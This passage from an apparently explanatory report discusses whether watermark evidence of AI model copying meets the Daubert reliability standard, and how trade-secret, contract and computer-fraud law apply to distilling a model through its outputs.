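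US federal judges also decide whether scientific evidence is reliable enough to admit. Tamim and Khan (2026), in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, list the usual criteria, the Daubert factors: whether a method is testable, peer-reviewed and generally accepted, whether standards govern its use, and whether it has a known error rate. They consider the error rate the critical weakness of text watermarks. GREW has the same weakness, because three clean models are far too few to show how often the test would flag a clean model as a copy.

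Even convincing proof of copying may not show that anyone broke the law. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, thinks a trade-secret claim over copying a language model through its outputs is very unlikely to succeed under US law, because anyone with an account can see ordinary outputs. In *Compulife v. Newman*, an appeals court allowed a trade-secret claim over the mass scraping of insurance quotes to proceed, but that case involved a proprietary database and allegations of copied code.

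Copying often breaks a service's terms of use, and Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* calls contract law the real battleground. According to Sokhansanj, breaking the terms doesn't usually violate US computer-fraud law, but using false accounts to get around a block might. If courts treat recommenders the same way, an owner would need server logs to connect the queries to someone who accepted the terms or evaded a block, since a watermark can't do this.
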